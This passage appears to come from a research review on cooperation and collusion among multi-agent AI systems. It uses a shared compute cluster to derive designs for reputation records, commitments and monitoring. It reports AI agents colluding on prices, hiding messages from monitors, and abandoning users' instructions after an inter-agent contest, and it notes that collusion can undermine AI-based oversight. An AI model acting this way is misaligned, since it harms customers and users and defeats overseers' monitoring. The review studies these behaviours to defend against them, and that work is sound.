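Openness may have failed to help because these leaders, unlike the monitors in Lie-Panis's argument, could not lose their posts for taking bribes. Members who saw the bribery could do little except contribute less. Baltaji and Varshney describe another experiment, by Seyedin and colleagues, in which leaders received a wage and had to win elections. Those leaders also made private deals, but publishing the group's results made them keep their promises.

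Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied a dishonest enforcer in a simulated town, where agents running a Grok model could steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the system that enforced the rules. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and convicted others on all 55 of its false accusations. The other agents could have proposed removing the culprits, but none did. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

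When agents in the town could report crimes from anywhere and the record could prove them, there were fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs of runs. But one agent committed at least 86 percent of the crimes, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and typically offended again within an hour of game time. Its prompt had encouraged it to commit crimes, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether sanctions would deter other agents. Software designed to block crimes before they happened stopped all of them, but the agents had no means of attacking it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues work for CoordX and designed the type system behind this software, though they registered their studies in advance and published their data.

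### When successful agents spread

Most of these experiments did not include evolution. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early exception. Its agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the half that had earned more survived and advised the new agents that replaced the rest. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase among those running Gemini 1.5, and fell among those running GPT-4o.

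Selection may not have caused these changes. A model asked to write a new strategy may tend to write a more cooperative one each time. García and Traulsen raise a similar objection to mathematical models in which random switching favours cooperative strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) therefore adds a neutral condition, without selection, to separate the effect of selection from the model's own tendency.

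Tewolde and colleagues applied selection to the models themselves. In the public goods game with repetition, cooperation rose from 33 to 99 percent of the possible gain as the better-earning models spread. The final population earned an average of 1.50 a round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B would have earned between 1.24 and 1.31 against it, so none of them could have invaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini earned almost exactly the same, so their shares of the population could drift.

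This is encouraging, but the population only had to resist six existing models, and nobody could introduce a new strategy. Willis and colleagues allowed many more strategies, and in their groups of 64 the selfish ones took over. The groups in *CoopEval* also had only three members, who could see exactly what each other member had done. Baltaji and Varshney also cite work by Horibe and colleagues in which language-model agents failed to develop norms that could withstand invasion by free riders.

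## What should a designer of a multi-agent system take from the models?

Suppose eight companies rent a computing cluster together, and each has an AI agent that runs jobs on it. Each agent can either hold back or submit extra jobs that slow down everyone's work. As in the eight-player game, an agent that holds back gives up 1 and saves the group 2 in delays, shared equally among all eight. Each agent then earns 1 if all hold back and 0 if none do, while a lone overuser earns 1.75.

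Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar case. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The simplest remedy is to give each company an eighth of the capacity and reject anything above that. This kind of prevention has some experimental support, since software that blocked crimes in advance stopped all of them in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. But fixed quotas waste capacity when one company is busy and another is idle, and they cannot stop abuses the software doesn't measure, such as marking every job as urgent. The three mechanisms are useful where quotas are too rigid or too easy to evade.

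### Pairwise help needs lasting identities

Suppose the agents can also lend each other idle machines, on the same terms as the pairwise help in the earlier illustration. An overuser then gains 0.75 but loses 0.4 for each partner that stops exchanging help with it, so three partners are enough to deter it. Models and experiments with people both support linking the two activities this way, but there is little evidence from AI agents.

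The designer has to record how much each agent used, show the record to the agent's partners, and keep it attached to whoever is responsible. In models of repeated play, each player normally has a fixed identity, but Anthropic points out that a user can copy an agent or repurpose it at will. If partners help every newcomer, an agent can overuse the cluster under one name and collect help under the next. If partners refuse to help a new name for one round, an agent with seven partners loses 2.8 by changing names, but so does an honest newcomer.

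The record should belong to the company, so that replacing an agent doesn't erase it. Quotas and votes should too, or a company could get more of both by registering extra agents. This advice is an inference, but an experimental result in *CoopEval* makes it more urgent. Language models cooperated more with newcomers than with partners who had just cooperated, which would reward an agent for changing its name.

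*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends unique identifiers for agents because they would make reputation systems possible. It also warns that monitoring threatens privacy. In the cluster, the record can leave out what a company was computing, because partners only need to know whether the company exceeded its share.

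### Alliances need a way to commit

In the model of voluntary alliances, five agents hold back and three free ride. A designer can improve on this by supplying a program that limits the signatories' use of the cluster only if enough agents sign. The designer must then choose how many signatures to require. The table assumes that each agent intends to sign but fails to do so 5 percent of the time.

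| Signatures required | Chance of getting enough | Payoff for refusing while the other seven sign |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 0 |
| 7 | 94% | 1.75 |

Requiring all eight signatures removes the reward for refusing, but a single failure ends cooperation. This happened in *CoopEval*, where some models often failed to delegate their moves to a mediator. Requiring seven allows for one failure but lets one agent free ride.

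A designer who can exclude agents from the cluster doesn't face this choice. If one company refuses to sign and loses access, it earns 0, while the remaining seven can still earn 1 each by holding back, provided they share all the savings. This is an inference from the payoffs, and it depends on the cluster being able to reject that company's jobs.

The program should also restrict what agents can promise. Hammond and colleagues warn that a device that makes promises believable can do the same for threats. In the model of zero-determinant (ZD) alliances, four of the eight agents would be enough to extort the others without limit. The companies may also object to what their agents agree to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had instructions to convert the same program into three different languages. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, they agreed to hold a performance contest,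 and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

It therefore seems sensible to accept only promises about the signatories' own use of the cluster, within limits each company has approved, though this too is an inference. Hammond and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the kinds of commitments AI systems can make and developing fair ways to renegotiate them.

### Institutions need a levy, a monitor and penalties

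Suppose that monitoring the cluster costs 0.8 a round, or 0.1 per company. According to both the model of punishment funds and experiments with people, the fund has to penalise companies that don't pay into it as well as those that overuse the cluster. The designer can do this by collecting the levy before accepting any jobs and denying access to any company that doesn't pay.

The monitor must then make overuse unprofitable. If it catches an overuser with probability p and wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability e, a fine of F deters overuse when

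(p − e) × F > 0.75.

The fines in the table are the lowest that work at each level of accuracy.

| Chance of catching an overuser | Chance of accusing an honest agent | Fine needed | Honest agent's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.67 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 5% | 3.75 | 0.19 |

Larger fines can compensate for a weak monitor, but honest agents then lose more when they are falsely accused. An overuser would also pay a bribe of up to the amount of the fine. In theory, spending the levy on better detection reduces both problems.

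All eight companies should be able to check the monitor's decisions against the same record. This advice has experimental support, since such checks defeated the dishonest enforcer in the simulated town. If the monitor is an AI system, it should also run a different model from the agents. Anderson recommends this in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* because copies of a model can all start misbehaving in the same situation. This second recommendation is an inference from a few incidents.

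An institution is probably the best starting point for eight known companies sharing a cluster, because the cluster has to record its jobs anyway. The companies could then respond to abuses that they notice and the monitor misses by refusing to help the offender.

### Where AI agents differ from evolving players

Many of the models explain how cooperation can begin in a population of defectors. A designer can put all eight agents under the same rules from the first day, so whether punishers could spread when rare matters less than maintaining the system and preventing abuse.

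Drift remains a problem because, as long as no agent overuses the cluster, nobody can tell which partners would still refuse to help an overuser. A designer could find out by having a test agent occasionally overuse the cluster and recording how the others respond. This suggestion is an inference from the models in which mistakes or variety expose players who have stopped retaliating.

The designer's power is also limited because somebody must first persuade the companies to accept the rules, and the companies can leave if another cluster offers them more. The results on voluntary participation therefore still apply to the companies, even where the agents have no choice about participating.

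The models also assume that players change by copying others who earn more. Hammond and colleagues describe other ways AI agents change. Training adjusts them towards an objective, developers and users replace those that perform badly, and people or other programs rewrite their prompts.

First, many agents can change at once. Models of invasion usually introduce one newcomer at a time, but several companies may install the same update overnight. Suppose the update makes six of the eight agents overuse the cluster and stop helping. Each of the other two then has only one partner that would punish it, and the 0.4 it would lose is less than the 0.75 it would gain. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing updates gradually, and suggest that regulators may need to control their timing for the most important systems.

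Second, penalties have to affect whoever decides how an agent changes. If a fine only lowers a score inside the cluster, a company may keep a greedy agent because it finishes jobs quickly. Charging the fine to the company's account gives it a reason to retrain or replace the agent. An agent that learns from its own rewards also has to be fined during training. Both points are inferences.

Third, a company should not choose agents by ranking them against others in the same cluster. An overuser always ranks above the agents beside it that hold back, even when it would have earned more by holding back itself. Such comparisons limited cooperation in Foster and colleagues' model. Applying that result to choosing AI agents is an inference, but Hammond and colleagues also warn that selecting on relative performance can favour spiteful or aggressive systems.

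### Copies of the same model

An agent may also share a cluster with copies of itself. If k of the eight agents are copies that always make the same choice, each copy earns 0.25k − 1 more when all the copies hold back than when they all overuse, whatever the other agents do. Five or more copies therefore gain by holding back, as an alliance of five does, but they don't need an agreement.

Hammond and colleagues explain how an agent might reach this conclusion by reasoning that a sufficiently similar opponent will probably make the same choice. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning even for a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but it is invalid in standard game theory because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

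In practice, similar agents do not reliably cooperate. When Anthropic had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Copies that share a cluster may likewise submit their jobs at the same moment and resubmit them together when the cluster rejects them. Giving the copies different waiting times would help with that but would not change their incentive to overuse the cluster.

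### Cooperation against outsiders

The greatest danger is that the agents' cooperation harms outsiders. Suppose the eight companies also sell competing services and let their agents set the prices. The agents can use the same records, commitments and threats to keep prices high. The customers' losses don't appear in the payoffs that determine whether cooperation is stable.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether language models would collude in a simulated market with four sellers. Each agent set a price in each of 200 periods. Its instructions were to maximise its company's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with as little step-by-step reasoning as possible, and repeated every combination 20 times.

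With production costs of 1, sellers who competed would each charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 per period. At the monopoly price of 2.05, they would each earn 0.20. The table shows how much of that extra profit the agents earned when all four ran the same model.

| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

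GPT-5 nano did not behave competitively either. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove too many customers away.

This market is a repeated dilemma like the public goods game. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08. If the others respond by competing permanently, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period. Keeping the price high is therefore more profitable than this cut if the chance of another period is above about 0.54. The same threat that sustains contributions to a common pool can also sustain a cartel.

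Mixing different models did not by itself reduce collusion. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average market with four sellers running the same model. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting its own price. Firms outside a cartel gain in a similar way in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model.

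Some other differences between sellers may weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less access to past prices. It was still 21 percent when one agent ran a smaller version of the model.

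Adding sellers lowered prices only beyond a certain point. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But a designer should not rely on the number of sellers alone, because Anthropic observed collusion in experiments with three to eight agents. The agents agreed on minimum prices within three rounds when they had a private channel, and they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had no direct way to communicate.

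Hammond and colleagues describe a field study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent. According to Lee, margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three main ways in which systems of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and failure to coordinate on a shared goal. They warn that agents can learn to collude even if nobody intends it, and may hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages undetected 26 percent of the time. Collusion also threatens safety methods that use one AI system to check another, including the cluster's monitor. They note that most research on collusion covers only simple settings, and they call for better ways to detect and prevent it.

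An institution can also reduce collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) applied public sanctions to markets in which language models choose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, external enforcement reduced collusion, but a prompt forbidding it did not. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so prompts may work for some models, but enforcement seems safer to rely on.

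In the cluster, the agents should therefore share information about computing use but not about prices, and the commitment program should reject agreements about anything except the cluster. A customer representative should also have access to the monitor's records. These recommendations are inferences. Following them would make collusion harder but would not rule it out, since Lee's agents needed only a history of prices to collude.

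### What large agent teams do now

The largest agent teams often avoid competing interests because one organisation owns every agent. A company that ran at least five of the eight agents in the cluster would gain by having them hold back, as five copies do.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that Anthropic used to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database.

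Common ownership did not stop the agents from exhausting shared resources. Anthropic first tried running them on a single machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine instead of asking the agents to manage those resources together.

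This arrangement most resembles a central institution among the three mechanisms. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a second system reviewed the agents' actions afterwards, and a grader checked the proofs. But the agents paid no levy, and the main safeguards blocked actions instead of fining agents for them. The database recorded who was working on what, yet Zhang, Peng and colleagues do not describe agents using it to reward or refuse each other. The agents also did not have to form an alliance, because the lead assigned the work.

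Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller team with a single owner. Sixteen agents worked on the same code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their success, like that of the larger team, is evidence that agents can divide up work, but it is little evidence of whether agents with competing owners would share a budget.

Proposals for infrastructure that agents with different owners could use come closer to the three mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues discuss several:

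| Proposal | Mechanism it could support |
|---|---|
| Lasting identifiers for agents | Pairwise dealings and reputation |
| Binding commitments, or access to each other's code | Alliances |
| Monitoring, incident reports and rules on liability | Institutions |

Developers have a commercial reason to provide some of this infrastructure, such as better ways for agents to communicate, because it makes their products more useful. Hammond and colleagues expect them to invest too little in monitoring and incident reporting, and think governments may need to support both. A company that reports its own failures bears the expense and embarrassment, while its competitors can learn from the report without bearing either.
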